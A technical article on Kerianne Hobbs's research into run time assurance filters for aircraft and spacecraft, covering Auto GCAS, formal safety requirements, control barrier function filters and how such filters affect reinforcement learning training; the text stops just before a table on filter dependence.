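# Kerianne Hobbs on run time assurance and safe reinforcement learning in aerospace

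## Hobbs's career, Auto GCAS and the writing of safety requirements

Kerianne Hobbs is an aerospace engineer who works on the safety of aircraft and spacecraft that fly themselves, wholly or in part. Her main subject is run time assurance (RTA), a mechanism that checks a controller's commands during operation and changes those that would break a safety constraint. Engineers also spell it "runtime assurance" and call it a safety filter or guardrail. The filter sits between the vehicle and the primary controller, which is the pilot, program or neural network that carries out the mission. Hobbs's early work was on filters that keep fighter pilots from flying into the ground. Since 2020 she has worked mainly on filters for controllers built with AI, especially neural networks that steer satellites.

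Hobbs joined autonomy programs at the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) in 2011, according to Castrejon's profile *AFRL researcher impacts community with runtime assurance*. The programs covered automated air refueling and two collision avoidance systems. One was the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which takes control of a fighter aircraft about to hit the ground, and the other was its counterpart for collisions between aircraft. Hobbs was on the Auto GCAS team that won the 2018 Collier Trophy, an American aeronautics award. Her dissertation was on run time assurance requirements for aerospace collision avoidance, and Georgia Tech's *Phd Defense by Kerianne Hobbs* (2020) announced that she would defend it on March 13, 2020. That year she also started a team at AFRL to work on the safety of AI-based control, and she told Castrejon that an AI-based autonomous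 system was, to her, "pretty much the ultimate challenge."

At AFRL, Hobbs directed Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space (STARS), a three-year program on satellites that maneuver near one another. She then moved to The Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that does research and engineering for US space programs, where she leads work on space vehicle autonomy and trust. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2025) still lists her at AFRL, while *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) lists her at The Aerospace Corporation by October 2026.

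### A controller too complex to verify in advance

STARS had four objectives: to train neural networks that control several satellites, to build RTA that removes hazards while keeping the spacecraft on its mission, to design an interface for a human operator to direct the autonomy, and to build a laboratory for testing the other three together. The operator supervises from the ground and can override the satellite, but does not approve each action.

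The networks come from reinforcement learning (RL), which trains a controller by trial and error, usually in simulation, to earn as much reward as possible. Training takes thousands to millions of simulated runs and produces a neural network control system, which turns observations of the vehicle's state into commands such as a thrust or a rotation. In the 2026 framework paper, Hobbs and colleagues describe these networks as small, typically with two to six hidden layers of 32 to 512 nodes. Most stay fixed after training, so the same observation always yields the same command.

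These neural networks need little computation, so they can run on a satellite's modest processor. But they are hard to check, because no engineer wrote the rule that the network follows and there are far too many combinations of position, speed and attitude to test one by one. As of 2026, formal proofs about neural networks cover only small state spaces and short periods of time.

In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, a tutorial for control engineers, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) distinguish four things that "check" can mean. Verification determines whether a system meets its requirements. Validation assesses whether it meets its users' needs, so a system can pass verification but fail validation if the requirements are wrong. Assurance is justified confidence, based on evidence from development, that the system functions as intended. Certification determines whether the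 system conforms to the standards for its class.

Designers of commercial aircraft must show that the aircraft stays within stringent safety constraints under any failure more likely than "extremely improbable", which means one in a billion flight hours. A single aircraft flying continuously would need about 114,000 years to log those hours, so nobody can establish the figure through flight testing.

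Hobbs bases the safety proof on the filter. The filter requires a model of the vehicle's physics and the safety constraints, but it can treat the primary controller as a black box. Verifying the filter therefore gets no harder as a neural network controller grows, and engineers need not repeat the verification when they retrain the network. According to the 2021 tutorial, RTA should raise confidence in a system but does not replace the need for some confidence in the primary controller.

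### Auto GCAS and its record

The standard example of RTA in service is Auto GCAS, which protects human pilots and entered the F-16 fleet in the fall of 2014. In May 2016 a student pilot over the Arizona desert lost consciousness in a turn at more than 400 knots and nearly nine times the force of gravity. The turn became a dive, and in under ten seconds the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000. An audio warning sounded in the cockpit, and the instructor, watching from another aircraft, radioed "two recover" at 12,500, 11,000 and 9,000 feet, but the student could not respond. Auto GCAS then rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

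Auto GCAS predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now and compares it with a digital terrain map raised by a safety buffer. The pilot keeps control while the path clears the raised terrain. When the path meets that terrain, the system takes over and flies its only maneuver on the F-16, a roll to wings level followed by a 5g pull. It returns control to the pilot as soon as the aircraft will clear the ground. In RTA terms, the maneuver is the backup controller, a simpler control law that takes over when the primary controller's command is unsafe.

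The developers ranked "do no harm" first among the system's requirements, "do not interfere" second and "prevent collisions" third, even though preventing collisions is the system's purpose. The tutorial by Hobbs and colleagues lists examples of each. Under "do no harm", the system must not start the maneuver during aerial refueling, at too low a speed, or when a subsystem that supports Auto GCAS has failed, and the pilot must be able to interrupt it. Under "do not interfere", the system must not start the maneuver during landings, and the pilot can switch the system off or choose a smaller safety buffer for low-level flying. The requirements to prevent collisions are the few lines of logic just described.

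The order makes sense partly because the navigation unit can fail. If it reports the wrong attitude, a system that put avoiding collisions first could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Aircraft are also rarely seconds away from hitting terrain, so a filter has far more opportunities to disturb a normal flight than to prevent a crash. Hobbs and colleagues report that the ordering was critical to pilots' acceptance of the system.

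The developers needed a measurable criterion for "do not interfere." They called an activation a nuisance if it came before an alert pilot would have pulled up anyway, and they measured how early it came by "time available," which is zero if the recovery would just scrape the ground and increases the earlier the recovery starts. In a 1995 study, pilots flew toward the ground at various dive angles, bank angles, speeds and load factors, and started a recovery when they were no longer comfortable continuing. After each run they rated the timing, their anxiety and the aggressiveness of the maneuver. From these data the developers decided that a recovery with less than 1.5 seconds available would not count as a nuisance. At 400 knots, 1.5 seconds is about 1,000 feet of flight path. Comfort is the right measure for judging annoyance, but the pilots knew the ground was coming, so the results are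 of little use for predicting how late a distracted pilot would react.

One pilot told researchers that a single false "fly-up", a recovery when no collision was imminent, would probably lead pilots to turn the system off and lose its protection. Designers of elevator doors accept many false alarms because each causes a delay of only a few seconds, while a missed detection can injure someone. An unneeded recovery is much more disruptive for a fighter on a mission, so the tolerable rate is very low.

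In a profile written around the tutorial's 2023 publication in *IEEE Control Systems Magazine*, Castrejon credits Auto GCAS with saving 13 lives and 12 aircraft. This count leaves out how often the system activated unnecessarily or failed to act. Still, in each rescue, a filter correctly overrode its primary controller in ordinary service.

In one respect, this approach carries over well to a neural network. Nobody can verify a human pilot in the engineering sense either, and Auto GCAS works without any model of what the pilot is thinking. But the pilot is a trained expert who avoids the ground on nearly every flight without help, so the filter rarely acts. A learned controller may trigger its filter many times in one mission, which would make their combined behavior matter much more than it does in an F-16.

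The nuisance criterion also loses its basis, because an alert pilot is the standard for what counts as too early, and a network provides no such standard. "Do no harm" poses a harder problem. Auto GCAS stands down when a supporting subsystem fails, which is acceptable because a competent pilot still has the controls. A spacecraft filter that stood down would leave an unverified network in charge, so it needs another fallback. The maneuver itself also has no equivalent in orbit, where no single direction leads away from every hazard.

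Hobbs told Castrejon about two intermediate cases, a Calspan Learjet and the X-62A VISTA, which are test aircraft that carry new autonomy algorithms inside a restricted flight envelope. If the algorithm leaves the envelope, control switches to a human backup, who recovers the aircraft. A satellite has no one on board to serve as either the primary controller or the backup.

### From hazard to formal rule

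Spacecraft have collided because they lacked good rules and reliable systems. In 2005, NASA's DART spacecraft, which was meant to show that it could meet another satellite unaided, hit that satellite after a series of faults. In her dissertation, Hobbs asks what an automatic collision avoidance system for such a spacecraft should be required to do, and how an engineer could know that the requirements are consistent. According to the abstract, engineers generally design RTA systems ad hoc, even though the systems share elements across applications.

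Hobbs first studied Auto GCAS for elements that air and space systems share. She then wrote templates for formal requirements that fit a general RTA architecture, which allows for human interaction, system faults and interlocks. (An interlock prevents two states from occurring together, such as an elevator moving while its doors are open.) Finally, she filled in and analyzed the requirements for a conceptual spacecraft working close to another. She drew their content from the Auto GCAS study, guidance constraints in the literature and a structured hazard assessment, which starts from unacceptable losses and works back to the conditions that could cause them.

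Two 2021 conference papers address safety requirements for spacecraft. Hobbs, Collins and Feron focused on hazards in *Risk-based formal requirement elicitation for automatic spacecraft maneuvering*. The 2026 framework paper by Hobbs and colleagues cites it for the hazards that acceptable autonomy must avoid: operational ones such as collisions and running out of fuel, system failures such as structural or thermal damage, and loss of controllability. The other paper, *Formal Specification And Analysis Of Spacecraft Collision Avoidance Run Time Assurance Requirements*, presents its run time assurance architecture as the first for spacecraft to be formally specified and analyzed together with a fault monitor, an interlock monitor and a human-machine interface.

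The researchers first write a hazard as a rule in plain language, of the form "the spacecraft shall not...", and then translate the rule into a formula. For the early architecture they used past-time linear temporal logic, which adds operators about the past to ordinary logic. "Previously" refers to the last time step, "once" to some earlier moment, and "historically" to every moment so far. Formulas about the past suit an onboard monitor because it has data only on what has already happened.

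In this logic, the rule that the pilot shall be able to interrupt a maneuver could read: historically, if a maneuver was under way at the previous step and the pilot is now pressing "interrupt", then no maneuver is under way now. Writing the rule this way shows that it doesn't specify what happens if the pilot presses the button on the step at which a maneuver would begin. Somebody has to decide, and the decision becomes another requirement. In this sense, the process of formal specification itself elicits requirements, as Hobbs's abstract states.

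Engineers then analyze the requirements as a set. Compositional reasoning proves a property of each component under stated assumptions about its neighbors, then checks that the neighbors meet those assumptions. Model checking explores every state that a simplified model of the system can reach and, if a requirement fails, returns the sequence of steps that led to the failure. The Auto GCAS requirements contain a conflict of the kind these methods are meant to find. One rule requires a recovery whenever the predicted path meets the terrain, and another forbids a recovery when the wing meets the air at too steep an angle. Both conditions can hold at once, and then no design can obey both rules. Under the ranking, "do no harm" takes priority, so the system stays passive.

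Formal analysis can find a contradiction in the list but not a hazard that nobody thought of. The spacecraft was conceptual, so it had no flight record that could have revealed such a hazard.

### The constraints in STARS

STARS inherited its constraints from this hazard analysis. The program's scenarios involve a passive spacecraft, the "chief", and one or more active "deputies" that inspect it or dock with it. The program paper's introduction counts 14 constraints that the filter enforces at once, and its list sets out 11 kinds. Five concern movement through space:

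- The deputy must not hit the chief or another deputy.
- It must slow down as it approaches the chief.
- It must not stray too far away.
- If it loses thrust, its natural drift must not carry it into the chief over an extended period.
- Its speed along each axis has a cap.

Four more requirements concern rotation. The deputy must keep sensitive instruments from pointing at the Sun, hold an attitude that allows contact with a ground station, turn its solar panels to keep the battery charged, and stay under a maximum turn rate. The remaining two requirements limit component temperatures and total fuel use.

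Some of these constraints conflict. For example, turning toward a ground station may bring the Sun into the instrument's view. The prototype operator interface in STARS lets a person rank the constraints, change their values or turn them off. The Auto GCAS developers also ranked theirs, but in STARS the order can change from mission to mission.

Turning a rule on this list into an inequality often changes it. The tutorial distinguishes the constraint set, which holds all states that break no safety constraint at that moment, from the safe set, which holds only those from which the vehicle can keep satisfying the constraints from then on. Its example is a wingman who must keep 30 meters from the lead aircraft. A wingman at 31 meters and closing fast still obeys the rule but is about to break it. The same problem arises in *Run Time Assured Reinforcement Learning for Six Degree-of-Freedom Spacecraft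 Inspection* (2024), where a deputy must stay within 800 meters of the chief. Thrust changes speed at once but position only later, so a filter that checked only distance would act too late. The paper instead limits the deputy's outward speed to √(2*a*(800 − *d*)), where *d* is its distance from the chief in meters and *a* is the available braking acceleration. This is the highest speed from which the deputy can still stop within the 800-meter limit.

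### Slowing down on approach

The approach rule names speed from the start, which makes it a convenient one to follow all the way to numbers. In words, the deputy shall decrease its speed as it approaches the chief, which limits the damage if a fault occurs. As an inequality, in the form that *Run Time Assurance for Autonomous Spacecraft Inspection* (2023) gives it:

speed ≤ 0.2 + 2*nd* meters per second

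Here *d* is again the distance in meters, and *n* is the mean motion, the rate at which the chief orbits the Earth. It is 0.001027 radians per second, or one orbit about every 102 minutes. At 100 meters the rule allows 0.2 + 2 × 0.001027 × 100, or about 0.41 m/s. It allows 0.24 m/s at 20 meters and 0.2 m/s at contact.

The safety constraint is separate from the mission's goal. In the docking task of *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022), the deputy starts 100 to 150 meters out and succeeds once it is within 20 meters and moving at less than 0.2 m/s. Under the 2*n* rule, a deputy moving at 0.23 m/s at 20 meters would be safe but would not yet have docked.

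Orbital mechanics gives some support for the factor of 2. With the right starting speed, a deputy can circle the chief on an ellipse indefinitely without thrusting, so these ellipses are useful parking orbits after a fault. On an ellipse in the plane of the chief's orbit, the deputy moves fastest at its closest point, where its speed is 2*n* times the distance. With any slope below 2*n*, the larger parking orbits would exceed the speed limit. Ellipses tilted out of that plane are faster still and need a steeper slope.

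The papers derive different speed limits from the same English sentence. *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (Dunlap, Hibbard and colleagues, 2021), which Hobbs co-wrote, uses 4*n* for docking, which allows 0.61 m/s at 100 meters. The 2024 inspection paper uses 7.5*n*, which allows 0.97 m/s at the same distance and in the same orbit. The STARS paper reports that the intent of the requirements generally stayed the same, while their formal interpretation varied with the filter and the use.

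A speed limit is useful only if the thrusters can enforce it. If the deputy is heading straight for the chief exactly at the limit, the permitted speed falls as the distance shrinks. The deputy has to slow down at least as quickly as the limit falls, while also countering the accelerations from orbital motion. At 100 meters under the 2*n* rule, this requires at most about 0.002 m/s² of acceleration from the thrusters. The deputy in the docking studies has a mass of 12 kilograms and 1 newton of thrust along each axis, which gives 0.083 m/s², about forty times as much.

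Dunlap and colleagues prove a general version of this for their steeper slope and apply it out to 10 kilometers. But their inequality compares a thrust in newtons with an acceleration and leaves out the deputy's mass. With the mass included, braking at 10 kilometers would take 0.29 m/s², more than three times what the thrusters provide, and the guarantee holds only to about 2.9 kilometers. Docking begins well inside that range. On a straight approach along one axis, the separate speed cap of 10 m/s is also the stricter limit beyond about 2.4 kilometers, so the deputy would never reach speeds at which the thrusters couldn't brake hard enough.

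## How a run time assurance filter works and how to choose one

At every control step, the primary controller computes a desired command, such as a thrust or a turn rate. The filter takes this command and an estimate of the vehicle's state, and sends an actual command to the actuators. In the tutorial by Hobbs and colleagues, the filter must first keep the vehicle within its safety constraints. As far as that allows, it must also keep the actual command close to the desired one, so it passes safe commands unchanged.

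The Robotarium, a laboratory at Georgia Tech, uses this kind of filter. Outside users upload programs that drive its small wheeled robots, and checking every program in advance would take the staff too long. The filter alters only the commands that would lead to a collision.

### The wall example

The simplest vehicle in the tutorial moves along a line toward a wall at position 0. Its position *x* is negative until it reaches the wall, *v* is its velocity toward the wall, and the command *u* is an acceleration between −1 and 1. The only constraint is that *x* must not exceed 0, so the constraint set includes every velocity at every position up to the wall.

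Full braking from speed *v* takes a distance of *v*²/2, so the vehicle can stop in time only if that distance is no more than −*x*. While the vehicle approaches the wall, this gives the condition

*h* = −2*x* − *v*² ≥ 0

The states that satisfy it make up the safe set. (For a vehicle that is standing still or moving away, *h* is simply −*x*.)

The numbers in this example were calculated for this report from the tutorial's model, in meters and seconds. At *x* = −8, the speed limit for stopping in time is √16, or 4 m/s. A vehicle moving at 5 m/s there has not yet broken any constraint, but it needs 12.5 meters to stop, so it will hit the wall at 3 m/s even if it brakes fully from that moment.

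A set of states is forward invariant under a controller if a vehicle that starts in the set never leaves it. A safe set is a forward invariant part of the constraint set, so it depends on the controller as well as the vehicle. In the wall example, *h* changes at the rate −2*v*(1 + *u*). Under full braking, *u* = −1 and *h* stays constant, so the vehicle remains in the safe set. If it coasts instead, *h* falls until the vehicle can no longer stop before the wall.

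### Replacing a command or adjusting it

A switching filter, also called the Simplex architecture, predicts the state the vehicle would be in one step after carrying out the request. If that state is in the safe set, the filter passes the request. Otherwise, it replaces the request entirely with the backup controller's command.

Suppose the vehicle is at *x* = −8 and moving at 3 m/s, so *h* = 7, and the primary controller requests *u* = 1, full acceleration toward the wall. A switching filter that looks 0.1 seconds ahead predicts *x* = −7.695 and *v* = 3.1, where *h* would still be 5.78, so it passes the request. It passes the same request four more times. On the sixth request, with the vehicle 6.375 meters from the wall and moving at 3.5 m/s, the predicted *h* is negative and the command jumps from full acceleration to full braking.

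An optimization filter changes the command gradually. The main kind here, the active set invariance filter (ASIF), looks for the command closest to the request that satisfies a barrier condition. The condition starts from a theorem by the mathematician Mitio Nagumo: a vehicle stays in the safe set if *h* never decreases at the boundary, where *h* = 0. A rule that applied only exactly at the boundary would be useless in practice, so engineers use one that applies throughout the set:

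d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*α*(*h*)

The function *α* is zero at the boundary and increases with *h*. Deep inside the safe set, *h* may fall quickly, but the permitted rate of decrease shrinks to zero as the state approaches the boundary. If a suitable *α* exists, *h* is called a control barrier function.

With the simplest choice, *α*(*h*) = *h*, the condition for the same vehicle is −6(1 + *u*) ≥ −7. The largest acceleration that satisfies it is about 0.17, so this filter cuts the request from 1 to 0.17, while the switching filter still passes it in full. The designer can choose a steeper *α* to make the filter intervene later and more sharply. With *α*(*h*) = 5*h*, the request for full acceleration would pass here.

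The guarantee holds only if every state in the safe set has at least one permitted command that satisfies the barrier condition. In the wall example, full braking always satisfies it. For many vehicles, finding the closest command is a quadratic program, a standard optimization problem that computers solve quickly. The problem takes this form only if the command enters the equations of motion linearly.

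### Explicit and implicit filters

An explicit filter uses a safe set worked out in advance, such as the formula for *h* above. Such formulas are hard to find for vehicles with many state variables, and the ones engineers find often leave out states that are safe. In another example in the tutorial, a mass on a damped spring must keep both its position and its velocity between −1 and 1, so the constraint set is a square. The tutorial's safe set is an ellipse that covers about 69 percent of the square. Some of the excluded states lead to a violation, but others are safe, and an explicit filter keeps the system out of both.

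An implicit filter checks individual states during operation by simulating the backup controller from each one. A state passes if the simulated path obeys every constraint and ends in a backup set, a small set of states known to be safe indefinitely. The backup set might be parked states for a car, a loiter circle for an airplane, or one of the parking orbits described earlier for a satellite. Because the path ends there, a simulation of limited length can establish safety for all time. Auto GCAS is an implicit switching filter, though its test is simpler.

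The simulation takes computing time, but if the vehicle's mass or surroundings change, engineers can update it instead of deriving a new formula. Its prediction error tends to grow with the length of the simulated path. Engineers can do more work before the mission to find a larger backup set, which allows a shorter prediction and less computing during the mission. The simulation also checks only a finite number of points, so the path could break a constraint between two of them unless the filter adds a margin.

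### The 2021 docking comparison

Dunlap and colleagues built one filter of each type for the 12-kilogram docking spacecraft. All four enforced the distance-dependent speed limit and the 10 m/s cap along each axis. The primary controller was a linear-quadratic regulator, a standard control law that balances tracking error against control effort. The researchers made it aggressive and gave it no information about the constraints. Each simulation began 9.85 kilometers from the chief at 0.866 m/s and advanced in one-second steps. The implicit filters predicted the backup trajectory over five seconds.

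All four filters kept the spacecraft within the limits, which it broke without a filter. The explicit switching filter held it on the boundary of the safe set, while the explicit optimization filter acted earlier and kept it from touching the boundary. The implicit optimization filter's results looked identical to the explicit one's. The implicit switching filter chattered, switching rapidly between the primary and backup controllers.

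The computing times below are averages over 100 simulations, given as multiples of the fastest filter's time. The other columns are based mainly on the tutorial's analysis.

| Filter | Computing time | Conservatism | Abruptness | Sensitivity to prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit switching | 1.00 | Excludes safe states that the formula misses | Full replacement of the command | Low; predicts one step |
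| Explicit optimization | 3.25 | As above, and acts before the boundary | Gradual | Low; uses the model at the current state |
| Implicit switching | 11.31 | Excludes states from which the chosen backup fails | Full replacement; chattered in the docking test | Higher; grows with the prediction length |
| Implicit optimization | 13.33 | As above, and acts before the boundary | Gradual | Higher; grows with the prediction length |

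The task was easy for the implicit filters because both constraints limit speed, and a spacecraft within its speed limit can start braking at once. Their prediction was therefore adequate, although it did not establish safety for all time. Five seconds of full thrust changes the spacecraft's speed along an axis by only about 0.4 m/s, which is seldom enough to reach a parking orbit. To avoid an obstacle while moving at 10 m/s, the filter would have to predict about 120 seconds ahead, the time the spacecraft needs to stop. Computing time rises with the number of points along the path, so the implicit filters could be much slower on such a problem.

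Dunlap and colleagues recommend explicit filters wherever engineers can define a suitable safe set. They prefer switching when the processor is slow or a simulation must run faster than real time. For physical tests and operations they prefer optimization, if the computer can handle it, because it interferes less and works better with several constraints.

The number of constraints can determine which type of filter to use. Some switching filters have a separate monitor and backup maneuver for each constraint and respond to the most urgent danger first, as a pilot would. An aircraft about to hit the ground and cross a forbidden boundary might climb first and cross the boundary as it climbs. An optimization filter instead looks for one command that satisfies both constraints. In STARS, Hobbs and colleagues combined the two methods, using an ASIF for most of the constraints and a switching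 filter for those they could not write as barrier functions, such as limits on fuel use.

### When control returns to the primary controller

An unlatched filter returns control to the primary controller as soon as that controller's command is safe again. This keeps interruptions short but can cause chattering, in which the backup repeatedly moves the vehicle slightly inside the boundary and the primary controller pushes it back out. Chattering wears out actuators. One remedy is hysteresis, which sets a stricter threshold for returning control than for taking it.

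A latched filter keeps the backup in control until a separate release condition is met, such as a fixed time, a particular vehicle state or an operator's approval. Auto GCAS latches briefly, until the aircraft is clear of the ground.

Dunlap and colleagues arrange the options as four plans. Plan A is the primary controller, and Plan B is an unlatched filter that corrects it. If the filter isn't enough, or an operator wants to investigate odd behavior, Plan C latches a backup controller that takes the spacecraft to a parking orbit. Plan D is a last resort to avoid losing the spacecraft, such as a safe mode that points the solar panels at the Sun and the antenna at the Earth.

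All of these protect the spacecraft, but Plans C and D interrupt its mission. In their 2026 framework paper, Hobbs and colleagues also describe "reversionary" guardrails, which switch to a simpler controller that can complete the mission. Such a controller could take over from a malfunctioning neural network, as a pilot takes over when Auto GCAS disengages.

### What the guarantee depends on

The tutorial states that an assured filter keeps the entire system safe for all time "regardless of the chosen primary controller." This holds mathematically because the proof assumes nothing about what the primary controller requests. But the proof does assume that the model and state estimate are accurate, the actuators deliver what the filter commands, and a safe command exists. The tutorial warns that its guarantees are invalid when the real vehicle departs significantly from the model.

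In the wall example, small errors are enough to cause a crash. Suppose a force missing from the model accelerates the vehicle toward the wall at 0.2 m/s², so that full braking slows it at only 0.8 m/s². A vehicle 8 meters from the wall and moving at 4 m/s, which the filter classifies as safe, now needs 10 meters to stop and hits the wall at about 1.8 m/s. If braking works as modeled but the position estimate is wrong, and the true distance is 7 meters instead of 8, the vehicle hits the wall at about 1.4 m/s.

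A disturbance-robust filter adds an unknown disturbance of limited size to the model and requires the barrier condition to hold for every disturbance within that limit. With disturbances of up to 0.2 m/s², the speed limit at 8 meters falls from 4 to about 3.6 m/s, which lets the vehicle stop in time. An implicit version predicts a region that contains every state the vehicle could reach, instead of a single path. These filters protect only against disturbances up to the assumed limit, so engineers have to justify that limit, and a higher limit shrinks the safe set.

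To detect faulty sensors, the tutorial recommends monitors that check whether data are arriving and whether the values are plausible. These checks catch a dead sensor more easily than one whose readings are off by a meter.

The hardest assumption to satisfy is often that a safe command exists. In the wall example, the rate of change of position is *v*, which does not contain the command *u*, so a barrier condition on position alone cannot restrict the command. High-order control barrier functions address this by also using the constraint's later rates of change. With the simplest settings, this method permits 8 m/s at 8 meters, twice the speed from which the brakes can stop in that distance. At 5 m/s and the same distance, the barrier condition requires *u* = −2, which is outside the permitted range. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*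 (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) provides tests that certify in advance where a solution exists, but mainly for linear vehicle models and constraints. Docking has linear equations but a nonlinear constraint, the distance-dependent speed limit.

The problem occurs in Hobbs's own joint papers. For example, in *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions*, Molnar, Kannan and colleagues (2024) designed a filter that keeps an airplane away from other aircraft and forbidden airspace. Their proof places no limits on acceleration or on roll and pitch rates. They acknowledge that they would lose the formal guarantee if they capped the commands or relaxed the safety constraint so that a solution exists. Instead, they tuned the filter so that its commands stayed within reasonable bounds in simulation.

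In *Run Time Assurance for Simultaneous Constraint Satisfaction During Spacecraft Attitude Maneuvering*, McQuinn, Hamilton and colleagues (2024) tested an ASIF on a simulated satellite with six constraints on its rotation, temperature and power. When the constraints conflicted, a slack variable let the optimizer break the communication constraint at a high penalty. They ran 5,000 simulations of 2,000 seconds each, starting from random states that satisfied all the constraints with a margin. The filter kept the satellite within every constraint other than the communication one in 98.32 percent of the simulations.

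The remaining 84 runs failed even though the simulated state measurements were exact, there were no disturbances and the primary controller issued no commands. None would have failed if the proof's assumptions had held. The sensor pointed too close to the Sun in about half of the failed runs, and failures were more common when a reaction wheel, one of the spinning wheels that turn the satellite, started near its speed limit.

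In the simulations by McQuinn and colleagues, the primary controller's request passed through unfiltered whenever the optimizer found no solution. If that controller were a neural network, the network would control the satellite without a filter when the constraints were hardest to satisfy. The tutorial instead recommends a backup controller that takes over when the optimizer fails.

Independent work raises further problems with optimization filters. According to *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), a late answer from the solver can undermine safety just as a missing one can, and a maximum solving time is hard to guarantee if commands enter the equations of motion nonlinearly. The paper also warns that small fluctuations near the boundary can make these filters chatter, whereas the tutorial treats smooth changes in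 command as a main advantage over switching.

A filter can also keep a vehicle safe but prevent it from reaching its target. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) points out that this can happen even if the primary controller alone would bring the vehicle to its target from any starting point. According to *Safe Stabilising Full-Order Affine Control Barrier Functions for Linear Systems (Extended)* (2026), the vehicle may stop in the wrong place, circle endlessly or drift without limit. For example, a satellite whose target lies directly behind a forbidden zone might halt at the zone's edge because the primary controller keeps directing it into the zone.

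Drift is possible because a barrier condition restricts only part of the vehicle's motion. *When are safety filters safe?* (2025) examines the unrestricted part and gives a condition under which the state stays bounded for one type of control law. According to *Dynamical Properties of Safety Filters for Linear Systems* (2026), these behaviors are still hard to predict even for linear vehicle models. The paper on safe stabilising functions offers a remedy for linear systems, which is to design the primary controller so that the filter never has to act. With this remedy, engineers can no longer treat the primary controller as a black box.

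### Access, verification and cost

A filter also needs access to the right commands. On some satellites, the autonomy sends only waypoints, such as a position or attitude to reach, and another supplier's software turns them into thrust or torque. Hobbs and colleagues pointed out in 2026 that a filter at the waypoint level has to be a switching filter or a command governor, which adjusts the target given to a controller instead of the controller's output. Such filters tend to intervene unnecessarily and can directly enforce fewer kinds of constraints. Limits on torque and velocity are especially difficult to enforce.

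Engineers need to verify the filter itself, since a faulty filter could turn a safe command into a dangerous one. Supporters of switching filters argue that simple logic and a fixed backup maneuver make the filter easier to verify. Some engineers verify the backup controller thoroughly before use, while others let an unverified program propose backup trajectories and verify only the monitor that checks them. If the program fails to produce a new safe trajectory, the vehicle follows the last one that passed.

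Equation 23 in the 2022 preprint of the tutorial has its inequality reversed. It turns the backup controller on when *h* ≥ *ε*, where *ε* is a small safety margin. As written, it would run the backup controller deep inside the safe set and the primary controller near the boundary. The surrounding text and the tutorial's algorithms have the logic right.

The tutorial advises against RTA when a simple controller meets the requirements, or when engineers can adequately test or verify the primary controller by ordinary means. RTA can also be an unnecessary complication if a system's failure would threaten neither safety nor the mission. A filter adds cost, parts that can fail, evidence to gather for certification, and openings for a cyberattack.

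## Training a controller with and without the filter

Engineers can train a neural network without the filter and add it before flight, or they can run the filter throughout training. Filtering every command during training keeps the vehicle safe while the network is still making mistakes, which matters most when training on real hardware. But the network then never experiences the consequences of unsafe commands, so it may not learn to avoid them.

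### The benchmark tasks

To compare training with and without a filter, researchers need simulated tasks that include both safety constraints and a filter. Aerospace had no standard set of such tasks until 2022, when *Safe Reinforcement Learning Benchmark Environments for Aerospace Control Systems*, by Ravaioli, Cunningham and colleagues including Hobbs, introduced one. The set includes air and space tasks in two and three dimensions, interfaces for filters, standard evaluation metrics and an initial group of trained controllers for comparison.

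The aircraft tasks are formation rejoins, in which a wingman must enter a region defined relative to a lead aircraft and stay there. The wingman uses throttle and heading in 2D, plus climb angle and roll in 3D. None of the aircraft tasks involves avoiding the ground, the problem that Auto GCAS solves. The spacecraft tasks are docking in 2D, docking in 3D, and docking with a satellite that can thrust in only one direction and turns using a single reaction wheel. Controllers trained on an early release of the 3D docking task could not yet complete it successfully.

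Docking uses the Clohessy–Wiltshire equations, a linear approximation of how a deputy moves relative to a chief in a circular orbit. With *x* pointing away from the Earth, *y* along the chief's motion and *z* perpendicular to the orbit, they are

*ẍ* = 3*n*²*x* + 2*nẏ* + *a*₁

*ÿ* = −2*nẋ* + *a*₂

*z̈* = −*n*²*z* + *a*₃

One dot means velocity and two dots mean acceleration, *n* is the mean motion, and *a*₁ to *a*₃ are the accelerations from the thrusters. The orbital terms are weak, but their effect accumulates over time. A deputy that starts at rest 100 meters above the chief and never thrusts is about 178 meters from the chief after 700 seconds, which is roughly how long a careful approach takes.

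In the version of docking that Hobbs and colleagues studied most closely, the network receives the deputy's position and velocity, six numbers in 3D, and outputs a thrust along each axis once a second. The reward is 0.0125 for each meter the deputy closes, which adds up to between 1 and about 1.6 over the approach. Docking adds 1, while crashing, straying beyond 200 meters or running out of time subtracts 1. These rewards don't account for the distance-dependent speed limit. Researchers can add a penalty of at least 0.1 for each second over the limit, or a penalty of 0.001 for each second in which the filter intervenes.

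### The ablation study

Nathaniel Hamilton, Kyle Dunlap, Taylor Johnson and Hobbs wrote the team's main study of this question, *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, in 2022 and published it in 2023. An ablation study removes parts of a system one at a time to see what each contributes.

The researchers had tried to replicate earlier work on safe reinforcement learning from its original source code and found that the comparisons unfairly favored the safe methods. Some studies started only the safe agents from an easier range of conditions. Others made the ordinary agents learn to recover from events that no real vehicle could recover from, such as crashes, or tuned the learning settings only for the safe method. Once the researchers corrected for these differences, almost all the claimed improvements disappeared. Many studies had also reported only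 one training run, although a run's random seed can determine whether the agent succeeds.

For their own comparison, they trained 880 agents, with ten seeds for each combination of settings. The three environments were 2D docking, 3D docking and a pendulum that the agent must keep upright. The two learning algorithms were proximal policy optimization (PPO), which learns from the actions its current policy has just chosen, and soft actor-critic (SAC), which learns off-policy and favors actions it has rarely tried. Docking covered all four filter types and five training configurations:

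- No filter and no penalty.
- No filter, with a penalty for breaking a constraint.
- A filter, with no penalty.
- A filter, with a penalty whenever it intervenes.
- A filter with corrected actions, where the training data record the command the filter sent instead of the one the agent requested.

The pendulum experiments used only an implicit switching filter and four of the configurations. After training, each agent ran 100 tests with the filter on and 100 with it off.

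### Filter dependence

A controller is filter-dependent if it performs safely or well only while the filter is active. The clearest cases came from PPO and the implicit switching filter, with the following shares of successful dockings.

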